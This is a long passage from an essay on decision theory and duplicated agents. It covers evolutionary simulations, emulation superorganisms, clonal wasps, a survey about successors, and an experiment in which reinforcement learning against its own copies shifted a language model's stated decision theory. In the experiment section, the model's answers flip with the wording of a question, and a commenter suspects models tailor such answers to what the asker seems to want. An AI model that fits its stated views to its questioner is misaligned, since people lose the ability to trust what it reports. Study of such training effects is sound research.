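FDT agents also did well in six runs of 1,000 generations with payoffs drawn at random from the whole numbers between 1 and 1,000. In another run, CDT agents initially outnumbered FDT agents by about nine to one, but FDT agents came to dominate within 1,500 generations. Without mutation, the ratio didn't change. While FDT agents were scarce, they defected like the CDT agents, so selection couldn't favour them until mutation had made them common. Topper reports that they began to cooperate when the two types were about equally common. But under their decision rule, FDT agents with a 90 per cent signal and the original payoffs should start cooperating when they make up only about 6.5 per cent of the population, so the delay is hard to explain.

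In another simulation, 3,000 agents, half CDT and half FDT, faced a version of Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes. One box always holds 1,000 units. The other holds 10,000 if the predictor expects the agent to leave the 1,000 behind when it sees both boxes full. When the predictor was right 99 per cent of the time, FDT agents averaged 9,910 and CDT agents 1,100, and FDT took over quickly. When Topper chose the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy at random, FDT dominated in three of six runs. If the predictor isn't accurate enough for the given payoffs, FDT agents also take both boxes, and neither type has an advantage.

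In a third game, everyone guesses a number from 0 to 100 and tries to match two-thirds of the average guess. With equal numbers of random guessers, CDT agents and FDT agents, the target is about 21.05. FDT agents guess the target, while CDT agents guess 23.68. The population settled at about 78 per cent FDT and 22 per cent CDT. But the program makes CDT agents leave other CDT agents out of their forecasts, which Topper concedes is a rather shallow treatment. CDT allows an agent to predict what its copies will guess, as long as it doesn't treat their guesses as dependent on its own.

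The prisoner's dilemma simulation has similar limits. FDT agents respond to the signal rather than to everything they know, so even in a population made up entirely of FDT agents, two of them will sometimes defect because of a false signal. The defectors always have selfish values. The simulation therefore shows that conditional cooperators can beat unconditional defectors when the cooperators recognise each other often enough, but it doesn't compare FDT agents with CDT agents who care about their copies or have bound themselves in advance.

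### Acts or whole policies?

One argument is that natural selection should instead produce followers of CDT. It begins with organisms whose genes fix what they do. If some do A and others do B, selection favours whichever act brings more reward. In a complicated world, no set of genes can list the best act for every situation, so an animal does better if it imagines performing each available act, compares the results and performs the best one. Knowing what happens when something intervenes from outside helps the animal predict the world, and when it applies the same knowledge to its own acts, it reasons roughly as CDT recommends.

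The argument assumes that an act affects reproduction only through its consequences. This is reasonable for an animal deciding where to look for berries, but it fails when other players can read the animal's dispositions or have inherited the same ones. The argument's proponents accept that selection may work against CDT where there are Newcomb problems. Its central step can also be read as either of two questions, "What if I did A?" or "What if I were built to do A?" These have the same answer for a solitary forager but different answers for a copy whose partner has the same design.

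The opposing claim is that selection favours whole policies, judged over a lifetime. Revenge is the usual example. As in the case of Alice and Bob, retaliating after a theft may only harm the animal that retaliates, but an animal that others know to be vengeful loses less food in the first place. On this view, selection produces animals that act as they would have committed themselves to act at birth. The claim is only about behaviour, so an animal that attacks because it is angry follows the policy without calculating anything.

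The two views differ when only one copy has buttons to choose between. Suppose each player is equally likely to be the chooser, and a few individuals have inherited the rule "give if you are the chooser". Such an individual gets nothing as chooser and gets 2 with probability *r* as recipient, so it averages *r* overall. A taker gets 1 as chooser and almost nothing as recipient, an average of ½. The giving rule spreads if *r* is above ½, just as it does when both players have buttons.

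But a selfish EDT agent takes once it knows that it is the chooser. Skyrms's parallel between selection and conditional expectation therefore holds only if one conditions on the inherited rule, rather than on a single act by a player who already knows its role. Among perfect copies, selection here favours the same behaviour as UDT when the utility function counts both copies.

Natural selection and UDT still differ on who counts as a copy. Suppose two unrelated lineages reason in exactly the same way. An agent that follows UDT or FDT, and knows this, treats their decisions as linked. But a mutation that turns one lineage's members into takers leaves the other lineage unchanged. The mutants get 3 units from each giver they meet in the other lineage, so they spread. The self-modified CDT agent has the same limitation, since it cooperates only with agents that inherit its modification, which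 plays the role that a mutation plays in natural selection.

We can't infer how an agent reasons from the behaviour that selection favours. Relatives might help each other because they treat their decisions as linked, or because each wants the other to do well. A chooser that follows CDT also gives in the one-sided game if it weights its copy's welfare at more than ½. Selection could therefore favour policies for their overall results and still produce animals that reason causally, if affection, anger and other motives make them want to act as those policies require. Someone who claims that selection produces a particular decision theory needs to show that changing the theory was easier than changing the motives.

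### Copying errors and impostors

Perfect copying protects givers because a taker's duplicate is also a taker. When copying is imperfect, a giver's duplicate can be a taker, who then gets 3 units. To see how much this harms givers, suppose everyone in a population becomes two copies, each pair plays with both sets of buttons, and the copies' offspring go through the same process. Each copy of a giver has a probability *m* of being a taker by mistake, while every copy of a taker is a taker.

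A giver about to be copied leaves 4(1 − *m*)² giving offspring on average, while a taker leaves 2 offspring, all takers. Givers therefore survive as long as (1 − *m*)² is greater than ½, which means the error rate *m* must be below about 29 per cent. Their eventual share of the population, shown in the table, is 2(1 − *m*) − 1/(1 − *m*).

| Error rate | Eventual share of givers |
|---|---|
| 1% | 97% |
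| 5% | 85% |
| 10% | 69% |
| 20% | 35% |
| 30% | 0% |

Takers gain from an error only once. When one of their offspring is copied in turn, both copies are takers and get 1 unit each. Because each pair of copies comes from a single ancestor, takers can't keep exploiting givers generation after generation.

A group that stays together lacks this protection. Suppose 100 copies play the version in which each gift of 2 units is split among the other 99, and the group replaces its members from within. A single taker among 99 givers gets 3 units, while each giver gets 1.98. Takers then multiply about one and a half times as fast as givers and can spread until few givers remain. Groups of givers still outgrow groups of takers, but a group will keep its givers only if something removes the takers or restarts the group from a single copy.

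Impostors are a greater danger when copies identify each other by a signal, because a signal is easier to fake than a common ancestor. Skyrms quotes Hamilton's remark that it makes no difference whether altruists meet because they are related or because they recognise one another. That is correct when calculating fitness at a given moment, but it doesn't account for faking. Topper's simulation contains no agent that sends the FDT signal but defects.

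Suppose an impostor appears in a population of FDT agents whose signals are 90 per cent accurate. FDT agents average 6.7 units against one another. The impostor gets 10 from the 90 per cent of opponents who take it for an FDT agent and 4 from the rest, an average of 9.4, so its type spreads. The FDT agents in the simulation know how common each type is, and they would stop cooperating once impostors made up more than 44 per cent of the population, after which everyone would get 4. Topper's finding that defectors could not displace FDT agents therefore depends on defectors being recognisable.

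### Selection among copied brains

People evolved without any means of copying their minds, so natural selection could not favour either forward-selfish or copy-symmetric values over the other. That might change if whole brain emulation (software that imitates a particular human brain closely enough to do the same work) became possible.

Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, argues that competition would favour "superorganisms", groups of related emulations whose members are willing to sacrifice themselves for the group's aims. He also stated the core of Armstrong's argument four years before Armstrong did. If A creates B and C and cares equally about both, Shulman writes, A's preferences will probably be best satisfied if B and C care equally about each other.

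Most of the advantages Shulman describes come from deleting emulations without resistance. An employer could save an emulation at its most alert, start a copy whenever a short task arose, and delete the copy afterwards. Shulman thinks this might increase output severalfold on tasks that take less than an hour. A superorganism could also try different kinds of training on thousands or millions of copies, keep the best and delete the rest. A forward-selfish copy would try to escape deletion, but one that values all copies equally would accept it if the fresh copy replacing it had as good a life and did more work.

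Under competition, lineages with these advantages would multiply. If emulations are cheap to copy, their owners will keep making more until an emulation's wages barely cover the cost of its hardware. A lineage with even a modest advantage in productivity could outbid the others for hardware, and self-concerned emulations that live on their wages could no longer afford to run. A country could forbid this, but Shulman expects that countries allowing it would gain economic and military power. He thinks only some form of global governance could prevent superorganisms from becoming dominant.

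Superorganisms could also deal with copying errors. Copies that begin with the same values may drift apart as they have different experiences, so Shulman suggests that members could agree to be deleted after a short time and replaced from the same saved state. This would restart the group from a single copy before takers can spread.

The economist Robin Hanson replied in *Shulman On Superorgs* that sharing values takes more resources than Shulman assumes. Values may not be stored separately from the rest of a mind, and parts of a large system that adapt to different conditions may develop different values. Detecting and correcting these differences could take a lot of resources. Constantly replacing copies from one saved state also has a drawback, because copies that have adapted to different tasks may be impossible to merge, and the single copy that does best on average may be much worse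 at each task than a specialist. Hanson adds that species and human organisations share values strongly in small units, such as a brain or a team, and much less in large ones. He accepts that workers copied from the same trained emulation would coordinate a little better, but sees no reason to expect this to extend to a whole civilisation.

Hanson thinks emulations could get most of the same benefits from property rights, contracts and trade. Before being copied, an emulation could agree that each copy will start with certain resources and will die when it can no longer pay for its hardware. This is a form of precommitment, so it can secure even the one-sided gift. Someone has to enforce the agreement, but emulations would need to protect their property from theft by copies of other emulations anyway. Hanson expects that applying the same rules among copies of one emulation would add little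 cost.

A commenter on Hanson's reply added that shared values alone aren't enough to make emulations form a superorganism. Emulations that all believe the individual comes first won't form one, just as two copies that exactly inherit a forward-selfish utility function become rivals.

Shulman and Hanson disagree largely about how much copies lose by enforcing contracts or by keeping their values the same. Suppose each copy loses *e* units under an enforced contract, or *v* units in checks and lost flexibility when values are kept the same. Copies that give under a contract end up with 2 − *e*, and those that give because they value each other end up with 2 − *v*. Selection favours the method with the smaller loss, provided that loss is less than the 1 unit each copy gains when both give. Shulman's argument requires *v* to be small and Hanson's requires *e* to be small, but neither estimates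 *e* or *v*.

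## How do clones, people and trained models treat their duplicates?

Some wasps live among thousands of their own clones. Psychologists have asked people how they would provide for two successors, and researchers have trained a language model against copies of itself. These cases can be compared on whether success counts for the single copy that achieves it or for the whole set of copies, but none of them tests a decision theory in an agent that knows it has been duplicated. Wasp larvae don't follow decision theories, and the people only imagined an accident. The researchers told the language model that it faced a copy, but they measured how training changed its choices and opinions, not how an agent with a settled theory behaves.

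### Wasps that die for their clones

The wasp *Copidosoma floridanum* lays its eggs in the eggs of moths. Each wasp egg divides into many embryos while the caterpillar grows. According to *Long-read genome assembly of the Japanese parasitic wasp Copidosoma floridanum*, one egg can yield more than 2,000 genetically identical wasps. Most embryos become larvae that eat the caterpillar from inside and emerge as adults. A few become soldiers, which have large jaws and attack intruders. Soldiers never reproduce and die once their siblings have eaten the host.

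Soldiers make up only a small part of the clone. In laboratory broods, a host contained about 57 soldiers on average, and a well-fed host produced about 1,200 adults. If every soldier could have become an adult instead, the clone gives up less than 5 per cent of its possible adults. If a rival clone would halve the number of possible adults and soldiers always prevented this, producing soldiers would raise the expected number of adults when rivals turned up in more than about 9 per cent of hosts. Rivals may be much more common than that, since 48 of 50 inexperienced females in the laboratory laid eggs in a host that another wasp had already used. A clone can also adjust its defences. *Sexual complementarity between host humoral toxicity and soldier caste* (Uka, Sakamoto and colleagues, 2016) reports that the number of female soldiers rises when other parasites invade.

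A soldier shares all its genes with its clone-mates, so Hamilton's rule weights their offspring the same as the soldier's own. The soldier is less closely related to clones from other eggs. For a female soldier, relatedness is about ¾ to a full sister from another egg, about ¼ to a brother and close to zero to a stranger.

In 2004, biologists in Georgia and Nottingham used these differences to test whether soldiers respond to kinship or to competition for food. They took caterpillars that contained a female clone and injected each with a mass of embryos from another clone, stained with a fluorescent dye. A day later they dissected the caterpillars and looked for soldiers with dye in their guts.

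| What the biologists injected | Hosts in which at least one soldier attacked it |
|---|---|
| Sisters from another egg | 12% |
| Brothers | 52% |
| Unrelated females from the same region | 68% |
| Unrelated females from another region | 76% |
| Unrelated males from another region | 77% |
| Tissue from an uninfected caterpillar | 7% |

Every injected clone would have eaten part of the host, so if the soldiers had been responding to competition, they should have attacked sisters about as often as strangers.

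The biologists then made food scarcer by starving some of the caterpillars for two days. The starved hosts reached little more than half the usual weight, and the number of adult wasps emerging from them fell from 1,206 to 485. The soldiers' behaviour hardly changed. They attacked sisters in 12 per cent of starved hosts and 18 per cent of fed ones, and unrelated females in 80 per cent of starved hosts and 76 per cent of fed ones.

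The sisters in these experiments came from different eggs, so they were not the soldiers' duplicates. How soldiers treat exact duplicates has to be inferred from ordinary broods, which the soldiers die defending. Clone-mates in these broods still compete for food despite their shared genes. The number of larvae in a clone is fixed before the stage at which the biologists withheld food, so the starved hosts produced fewer adults because some clone-mates died from lack of food.

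Wasp soldiers recognise kin by the membrane around each embryo, which also protects the embryo from the host's immune system. Giron and Strand (2004) note in *Host resistance and the evolution of kin recognition in polyembryonic wasps* that theory predicts a genetic recognition system will disappear if recognition is the only thing maintaining it. The membrane's protective function may therefore help to explain why the signal has lasted.

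A later experiment seemed to show the opposite. Dunn, Dunn and colleagues (2014), in *Higher aggression towards closer relatives by soldier larvae in a polyembryonic wasp*, put a single soldier in a dish with embryos of the opposite sex and watched for an hour. All 244 pairings were genetically equivalent to brother and sister, but the pair were more closely related when the females' father came from their mother's population than when he came from a different one. Soldiers of both sexes attacked the closer relatives more often. In another 63 trials that paired two soldiers, neither attacked the other.

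Dunn and colleagues offer two tentative explanations. A less closely related brood may be a sign that mates are scarce, which would make embryos of the opposite sex more valuable. Or the result may be a side effect of how soldiers detect other species, since the experiment used the larger, later soldiers that mainly fight those species. The two experiments hardly overlap, since the first compared sisters, brothers and strangers inside living caterpillars and the second compared two grades of sibling in a dish. The second result therefore doesn't undermine the large difference between how soldiers treat sisters and strangers, but the experiments don't justify assuming that aggression falls steadily as relatedness rises.

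When a wasp lays one male and one female egg in the same host, the female soldiers kill most of their brothers. This looks like a simple conflict of interest, but *Mass killing by female soldier larvae is adaptive* presents a model in which the dead males benefit too. A few males can fertilise all the females in the brood, and every additional male eats food that could have raised another mate for them. The model implies that the best number of surviving males is small, but above zero, for both sexes. It agrees well with field data, and puts the best killing rate at about 94 to 98 per cent. If 970 of 1,000 cloned brothers die, the 30 survivors carry the same genes as the dead. The males would have a reason to resist only if each one's success counted separately. (The model shows that males have no genetic reason to resist, which doesn't establish that they submit.)

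### People asked to provide for two successors

Woike, Collard and Hood (2020), in *Putting your money where your self is*, asked people to imagine an accident in hyperspace that would replace them with two people, A and B. The psychologists divided five features between the two: body, personality, memory, friends and possessions. If A inherited the participant's memory, for example, B had the memory of a random stranger of the same age and sex. Each participant saw one of the 32 possible divisions.

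In the first study, 704 Americans divided $100,000 of compensation between A and B before the accident. The most common choice was an equal split. Participants gave more to a successor who would have either their memory or their personality, while the other three features had no significant effect. The amounts differed more when one successor had both memory and personality, and over half the participants divided the money roughly equally when each successor had one.

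In the second study, another 821 participants had to name either A or B as sole heir to an indivisible inheritance. The odds of a successor being named heir rose by a factor of 9.5 if it had the participant's memory and by a factor of 3.7 if it had the participant's personality. Body and friends had much smaller effects, and possessions had no detectable effect. The fitted model implies that nearly four in five people would choose a successor with their memory and personality over one with their body, friends and possessions. Participants found the choice hardest when memory and personality went to different successors.

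These answers are hard to convert into a weight that people place on a duplicate. Someone who valued each dollar equally, whoever received it, would give everything to the successor she cared about more, however slight her preference. Few participants did anything so extreme. If extra money is worth less to a person the more she has, the weight implied by a 60–40 split depends on how quickly its value declines. The weight on the less favoured successor is 0.82 if the value of money rises with the square root of the amount, and 0.67 if it rises with the logarithm. The most common answer, an equal split, implies equal weights under either assumption.

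But an equal split may also come from a sense of fairness. Woike and colleagues cite an analysis of 83 studies in which more than a quarter of non-students split money equally with a stranger. Some of their own participants gave fairness as their reason, and 87 said they were trying to make up for what a successor had lost. Nobody received any of the money, either. The unequal splits are no better at measuring concern for a duplicate, since a successor who lacks both your memory and your personality is more like a stranger who looks like you. In the case closest to duplication in these studies, one successor has your memory and the other your personality, and most people split the money nearly equally.

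Participants also disagreed about whether they would be two people after the accident. Some strongly agreed that they would, and a larger number strongly disagreed. Others identified with only one successor or with neither. If people care only about the successors they identify with, the utility function is *w*₁ + *w*₂ for those who identify with both, the welfare of a single successor for those who identify with one, and zero for those who identify with neither. The average answer was close to indifference, but few participants held that view.

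The participants all decided before the accident, as the ancestor does in the evening. At that point, forward-selfish and copy-symmetric values both favour an equal division between exact duplicates. The two differ only in the morning, when one successor has the money and can keep it, and Woike and colleagues did not ask about that stage.

In an online discussion about copied minds, a few people described how they would expect to treat their own copies. One cared about both copies in advance but thought that each would stop caring about the other as soon as they separated, though they might still cooperate for decision-theoretic reasons. Another expected to persuade himself that he had worked harder than his copies and deserved a little extra. A third wanted to value every copy equally but doubted that he could keep it up. Whenever he made a sacrifice to help a copy, he would remember the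 sacrifice and not the benefit, so experience would gradually train him to stop. These were a handful of volunteers with an interest in the subject, so their answers don't show how common such expectations are.

The third man's prediction describes a copy that learns only from the immediate results of its own acts. Suppose two such copies take turns as chooser in the one-sided game. Both gain over time if both keep giving, but each will associate giving with a loss, because it receives the other's gifts on days when it did nothing and so doesn't attribute them to its own generosity. Researchers have since trained a language model in a similar way.

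### A language model trained against itself

In August 2026, *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* described an experiment on Kimi K2.6, a language model from Moonshot AI. The researchers trained it with reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to produce the kinds of answer that score well. They wrote 32 prompts, each describing a game against another instance of the model with the same prompt. In one game, each instance ran a market stall and chose whether to hold or slash its prices. In another, each instance wrote a haiku, and the score depended on whether the haiku mentioned a river.

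In many of the prompts, each player got 1 point if both cooperated and 0 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 2 and the cooperator lost 1. These payoffs are each 1 less than those of the two buttons. In other prompts, a lone defector got 10. The researchers avoided words such as "prisoner", "cooperate" and "twin", but Kimi reliably recognised the type of game.

At each step of training, Kimi answered each prompt 16 times. The researchers scored every answer by its average payoff against the other 15, then subtracted the group's average score. If 12 answers cooperate and 4 defect, each cooperating answer is scored against 11 cooperators and 4 defectors, and each defecting answer against 12 cooperators and 3 defectors.

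| Answer | Average payoff against the other 15 | Difference from the group average |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperates | 0.47 | −0.28 |
| Defects | 1.60 | +0.85 |

With these payoffs, a defecting answer scores about 1.13 more than a cooperating one in the same group, whatever the mixture, so training makes defection more likely and cooperation less likely. If all 16 answers cooperate, each gets 1 point, but none beats the group average, so cooperation isn't reinforced. Likewise, defection isn't reinforced if all 16 defect and get 0.

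Kimi's average payoff therefore fell during training. If it cooperates with probability *p*, its expected payoff against itself in the 2-point games is *p*, so training that drives *p* towards zero also drives the payoff towards zero. One commenter took this as a sign that something was badly wrong with the training method. Others replied that it was normal for standard reinforcement learning, which improves a model's score while treating its copies' behaviour as fixed. CDT evaluates acts the same way. The researchers cite a 2021 proof by Bell and colleagues that, in some settings where a learner's policy directly affects its rewards, certain learning methods can settle only on behaviour characteristic of CDT.

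### Did Kimi's opinions change too?

Training that rewards defection should produce defection, so the researchers were more interested in whether it would also change Kimi's opinions about decision theory. They trained Kimi for 70 steps, until its behaviour settled.

- They asked for the correct decision theory in an open question, with 1,000 samples. Kimi became 3.4 times as likely to name CDT.
- They used 130 questions from DTBench, a set of test questions about decision theory. On 24 of them, Kimi moved from an answer that fits only EDT to one that fits only CDT, and it moved the other way on 2.
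- They asked whether cooperating in a twin prisoner's dilemma is irrational. Kimi said yes in none of 20 samples before training and in 18 of 20 afterwards.

The change depended on the wording of the question. When asked instead whether the LessWrong forum recommends irrational behaviour in the twin prisoner's dilemma, Kimi said no every time, before and after training. Its reasoning tended to end in agreement with the forum's usual view that cooperation is rational. Kimi called cooperation irrational under one wording and defended it under another, so it hadn't adopted a settled theory.

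The benchmark also gives less support for a change in abstract opinions than the totals suggest. Of the 24 answers that moved towards CDT, 21 concerned particular situations, such as games with several parties or problems with a predictor. The other 3 were abstract, as were the only 2 that moved towards EDT. The evidence that Kimi's general views changed therefore comes mainly from the open question.

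These results compare Kimi before and after training. Training a second copy on the same prompts, but rewarding it for the pair's joint success, would help separate the effect of how the researchers assigned reward from the effect of practice with this kind of problem. A general loss of ability is unlikely to explain the change, since the trained Kimi still answered just under 90 per cent of DTBench's factual and reasoning questions correctly, and any decline was hard to distinguish from noise.

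Defection by a copy of this kind isn't proof of causal reasoning either. Two instances of a language model have the same probability of cooperating, but each draws its answer at random, so they can differ. In the 2-point games, as with the two buttons, EDT recommends cooperating only if doing so raises the probability that the other instance cooperates by more than ½. Suppose an instance initially treats every cooperation rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely. It should then put the other's probability of cooperating at ⅔ if it cooperates itself and ⅓ if it defects. The difference is only ⅓, so EDT recommends defecting. EDT also recommends defecting if the exact rate is already known, because the instance's own act then provides no new evidence about the other's. EDT clearly favours cooperation when the instance splits its probability between rates close to 0 and rates close to 1.

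The 10-point games raise a further difficulty because mutual cooperation isn't the best outcome for the pair. Two cooperators get 2 points between them, while a cooperator and a defector get 9. Two instances that wanted the highest total but could not agree on separate roles would each cooperate about 56 per cent of the time and average 2.5 points. A copy-symmetric agent would therefore want to defect some of the time in these games.

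The researchers say they chose a very simple setting so they could observe the effect with few resources. They think companies are very unlikely to train models on games that mirror the twin prisoner's dilemma so closely. More ordinary training with several agents might push models towards CDT much less strongly, though there could be far more of this training, and later training might easily reverse its effects. They also report that two stronger models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, each named functional decision theory as correct in all 100 samples. One commenter suspected that such answers are mainly fitted to what the person asking seems to want, since few people bring up these theories unless they like them. The same doubt applies to Kimi's answers before and after training.

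### Crediting the copy or the set

Of the three cases, Kimi's training most clearly rewards the individual copy. An answer gains when it does better than its copies, even at their expense. A soldier wasp has no offspring, so it can succeed only through its clone. The people dividing compensation were in between, because they provided for both successors but many favoured the one who would be more like them.

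A model can learn to cooperate in the same game if the researchers assign the credit differently. Suppose the copies cooperate with probability *p* in the 2-point game.

| What earns the reward | Cooperating | Defecting |
|---|---|---|
| The answer's own payoff | 2*p* − 1 | 2*p* |
| The pair's total payoff | 1 + *p* | *p* |

Cooperating is worth 1 point less than defecting under the first rule and 1 point more under the second. The researchers think companies probably use something like the second rule when they train several instances to work together on a task.

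A third method is to score whole versions of a model. Trainers could make many slightly different versions, have each play against itself, and keep those with the highest average scores. A version's average in the 2-point game equals its rate of cooperation, so trainers would keep the most cooperative versions. This resembles selection between wasp clones, whereas Kimi's training resembles selection within a group that mixes givers and takers. A company that tested several finished models and kept the one whose instances achieved the most together would also be selecting between clones, even if it had trained each model by rewarding single answers.

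Commenters disagreed about what models would learn from shared rewards. One argued that shared rewards should push a model's opinions towards EDT, functional decision theory or UDT, by the same process that pushed Kimi's towards CDT. Another thought commercial training would produce only the behaviour of a self-modified follower of CDT, which cooperates where that benefits the developer. A simpler possibility is that a model would learn to share its copies' goals and keep reasoning causally. It would then cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma, as a follower of UDT does, but still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

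## Is stability a reason to prefer a decision theory?

A forward-selfish follower of causal decision theory (CDT) has good reason to change its successors before a duplication. That becomes an objection to the agent's theory only with a further premise about what such a wish shows:

1. If an agent would, judging by its own theory, replace that theory in its successors, the theory is defective by its own standard.
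2. A forward-selfish agent that follows CDT and expects duplication would replace its theory in its successors.
3. Forward-selfish CDT is therefore defective by its own standard.

### What would the agent replace?

In the two-room case, the agent wants to replace her decision theory, since the ancestor would give up as much as 2 units to have both successors give. Not every duplication would make her want this, but one clear case is enough for the critic, because a theory of choice should cover awkward situations as well as easy ones.

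The two-rooms case doesn't clearly count against CDT itself, because "forward-selfish CDT" combines a way of reasoning with a set of values, and the ancestor can fix the problem by changing either. When only one copy has buttons, forward-selfish agents who follow evidential decision theory also take, so the fault there lies in the values. To use stability against CDT in particular, a critic needs a case in which the successors share the ancestor's values and she would still change how they reason. The version of Newcomb's problem with two copies who value each other equally is such a case.

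The ancestor also does not reject the values she holds on the evening before the copying. She wants successors who share them. The defect is in how her values pass to her successors, and she could admit this without thinking she had ever valued the wrong thing.

### An agent with no complaints

Armstrong's limiting case, a person who regards herself at every other moment as a stranger, shows how little it can take to pass the test. She would accept 1 unit of pleasure now in exchange for 100 units of pain tomorrow, and a fine due next week would not deter her from anything. Since she has no wish to alter her later selves, the premise about replacement implies that her values have no defect, even though she soon dies.

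One might reply that she ignores her successors rather than endorsing them, since she would let someone rewrite them in any way for a tenth of a unit now. A stricter test could require an agent to give something up, if necessary, to keep its successors as they are. She fails that test, but some equally strange agents pass it. One example is an ancestor who wants both copies to fare badly, and whose copies inherit that aim, still directed at both. Giving adds 2 units to the copies' total and taking adds only 1, so all three prefer taking and would resist an attempt to turn the copies into givers. A rule can even guarantee stability by forbidding changes to successors, as "press the left button and never alter a successor" does.

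A stable agent will not use any resources to fight its later selves. A designer might want that advantage, but it depends only on earlier and later selves agreeing, and they can agree on something terrible.

The limiting case also challenges forward-selfish values. In Part Two of *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit criticised the self-interest theory of rationality for treating differences between people as supremely important and differences between times in one person's life as unimportant. He argued that a self-interest theorist's argument against neglecting one's own future can be turned into an argument for morality, while the theorist's argument against morality can support a rival theory based on the agent's present aims. Similarly, if the copy in room 1 asks why it should give anything up for the person in room 2, a sceptic can ask why it should give anything up for the person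 who will wake in room 1 tomorrow.

Caring about every copy is stable, and so is caring only about the present moment. Forward-selfishness lies between them and is unstable. The ancestor would choose to have successors who care about both copies because of what she already values. Stability alone is no reason to prefer this to caring only about the present, since both are stable.

### Rational irrationality

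Suppose the ancestor does want to replace her theory. A defender of CDT can accept this and deny that it counts against the theory, because a theory can be true even if it would be more useful to believe something else or to be a different kind of agent. Parfit (2001), in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, gives the example of a robber who threatens to start killing Parfit's children unless Parfit unlocks his safe. Even if Parfit gives in, the robber may kill the whole family to avoid being caught. Parfit has a drug that will make him very irrational for a short time, and once the robber sees him take it, threats are pointless. While drugged, Parfit burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them. Taking the drug was rational even though burning the manuscripts was irrational, and it is no objection to a theory that it implies both.

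The philosopher David Gauthier disagreed, holding that an act is rational if it comes from a disposition that it benefits the agent to have. If he is right, an ancestor who turns her copies into givers also makes their gifts rational. Parfit answered with an imagined case on a desert island. A companion keeps threatening to explode a bomb, and Parfit makes himself someone who ignores threats so that he won't become the companion's slave. Then the companion, in a lapse, threatens to blow them both up unless he gets a coconut. On Gauthier's early view, it is rational for Parfit to refuse and die, because he had good reason to acquire the disposition.

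Gauthier later required that the agent still have reason to think that acquiring the disposition had made his life go better. Parfit replied that the disposition might have saved the agent's life once before, in which case he should still die for a coconut under the revised view. The view could be narrowed to dispositions that benefit the agent at the time of acting, but it would then no longer support keeping a promise that one could safely break, which was the kind of act Gauthier wanted to defend.

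These revisions matter for copies whose ancestor has turned them into givers. Gauthier's middle version supports giving when both copies have buttons, because becoming givers raised each copy's payoff from 1 unit to 2. It doesn't support giving when only one copy has buttons, because the change lowered that copy's payoff from 1 to 0. The narrowest version doesn't support giving in either game, because by the morning the disposition only makes a selfish copy give up a unit that it could have taken.

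Parfit credits the philosopher Shelly Kagan with a more general objection. Gauthier had argued that, by the self-interest theory, we should believe his theory instead. The two theories are incompatible, so if the self-interest theory is true, Gauthier's is false. If the self-interest theory is false, it doesn't matter what we should believe according to it. The same objection applies to arguing for updateless decision theory (UDT) on the ground that a follower of CDT would want updateless successors. If CDT is correct, the argument shows only that such successors would be useful. What a follower of CDT would want doesn't support UDT if CDT is incorrect.

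A critic could argue only that CDT undermines itself, without claiming that UDT is true. But the statement "it would be useful for my successors to follow another theory" does not contradict CDT, and a sufficiently perverse demon could make it true for followers of any theory. For example, if the demon gives 10 units to each copy of an ancestor who abandons UDT, an updateless ancestor abandons UDT. Without some restriction, the premise about replacement would make every theory defective.

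The natural restriction is to fair situations, where payoffs depend only on what agents do. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport's theorem about updateless agents has this restriction. It excludes the demon, and arguably the robber, because he responds to Parfit's state of mind. The two rooms still count as fair, because the buttons pay the same to everyone who presses them. Duplication is therefore a better example for the critic than most of those in Parfit's dispute with Gauthier.

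The ancestor's case also differs in kind from Parfit's. In his, the good results come from having the disposition, and he calls the acts "merely the unwelcome side-effects". The ancestor wants the acts themselves, since each gift adds 1 unit to the total she cares about. If she gives her copies copy-symmetric utility, their gifts are rational by her values and by theirs, and nobody acts irrationally. Parfit's description fits only if she leaves them selfish and changes how they reason, so that each copy gives against its own interests. Whether such a copy makes a mistake depends on whether her standard or its own applies in the morning.

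### Does an earlier self have authority over a later one?

On one view, a copy has no special reason to follow its ancestor's standard. In *Time-Slice Rationality*, the philosopher Brian Hedden argues that, for judging rationality, the relation between a person's earlier and later selves is not importantly different from the relation between two people. He defends two theses, mainly about belief. The first is that the attitudes someone ought to have at a time don't depend directly on the attitudes she has at other times. The second is that her beliefs about her own attitudes at other times play the same role as her beliefs about anybody else's.

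Hedden uses duplication as part of his case. Suppose a teletransporter scans a woman in New York, destroys her body and builds one duplicate in Los Angeles and another in San Francisco. Philosophers disagree about whether she is either of them, both or neither. Hedden points out that we can work out what each duplicate ought to believe from its present evidence, without settling the disagreement. We can extend the point to choice. To say what the copy in room 1 should do, we need to know its present beliefs and values, but not whether it is the person who fell asleep.

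The standard reply is that people whose attitudes don't fit together over time can lose money for certain. In Hedden's example, a woman thinks that *E* is 50 per cent likely and that *H* is 75 per cent likely if *E* is true. But if she learns that *E* is true, she will give *H* only 65 per cent. A bookmaker offers her bets that each look exactly fair at the time, plus a cent to tempt her.

| What is true | Early bets | Late bet | Total |
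|---|---|---|---|
| *E* and *H* | +$30 | −$35 | −$5 |
| *E* but not *H* | −$70 | +$65 | −$5 |
| Not *E* | −$5 | None | −$5 |

The agent loses a cent or two less than $5 whatever happens. Hedden replies that the agent's earlier and later selves are in a prisoner's dilemma. Two prisoners can both do badly without either being irrational, and the objection simply assumes that two selves of one person cannot.

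Defenders of CDT can excuse the rivalry between the copies by pointing out that the copies really are two people. But they need Hedden's view, or something like it, to explain why a copy may go against the ancestor's wishes. On his view, her wishes have no more authority over a copy than a neighbour's would, although the copy may have reason to cooperate with either person.

DiGiovanni turns the same view against updatelessness. He would reject the argument that a policy of giving is best even from the copy's own point of view, because the policy is best only relative to a prior that the copy no longer has, so the argument assumes updatelessness. His example is a traveller whom a driver will rescue from the desert only if the traveller is going to pay in the city. Carlsmith had asked why someone who would rig up a bomb to force himself to pay shouldn't just pay without it. DiGiovanni compares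 the rescued traveller to the traveller's mother, who meets the pair in the city and values her son's survival as much as he does. If a frail and harmless driver demanded that she burn $5, nobody would expect her to do it, because her son is already safe.

He grants that convincing oneself of updatelessness beforehand might be reasonable because of the benefits, but he worries that people will then apply the belief where it has none. Some duplicates never had an earlier self who could have gained from binding them. Other agents mistake an intention for a commitment. A selfish copy that gives in either case loses 1 unit by its own values and gets nothing in return.

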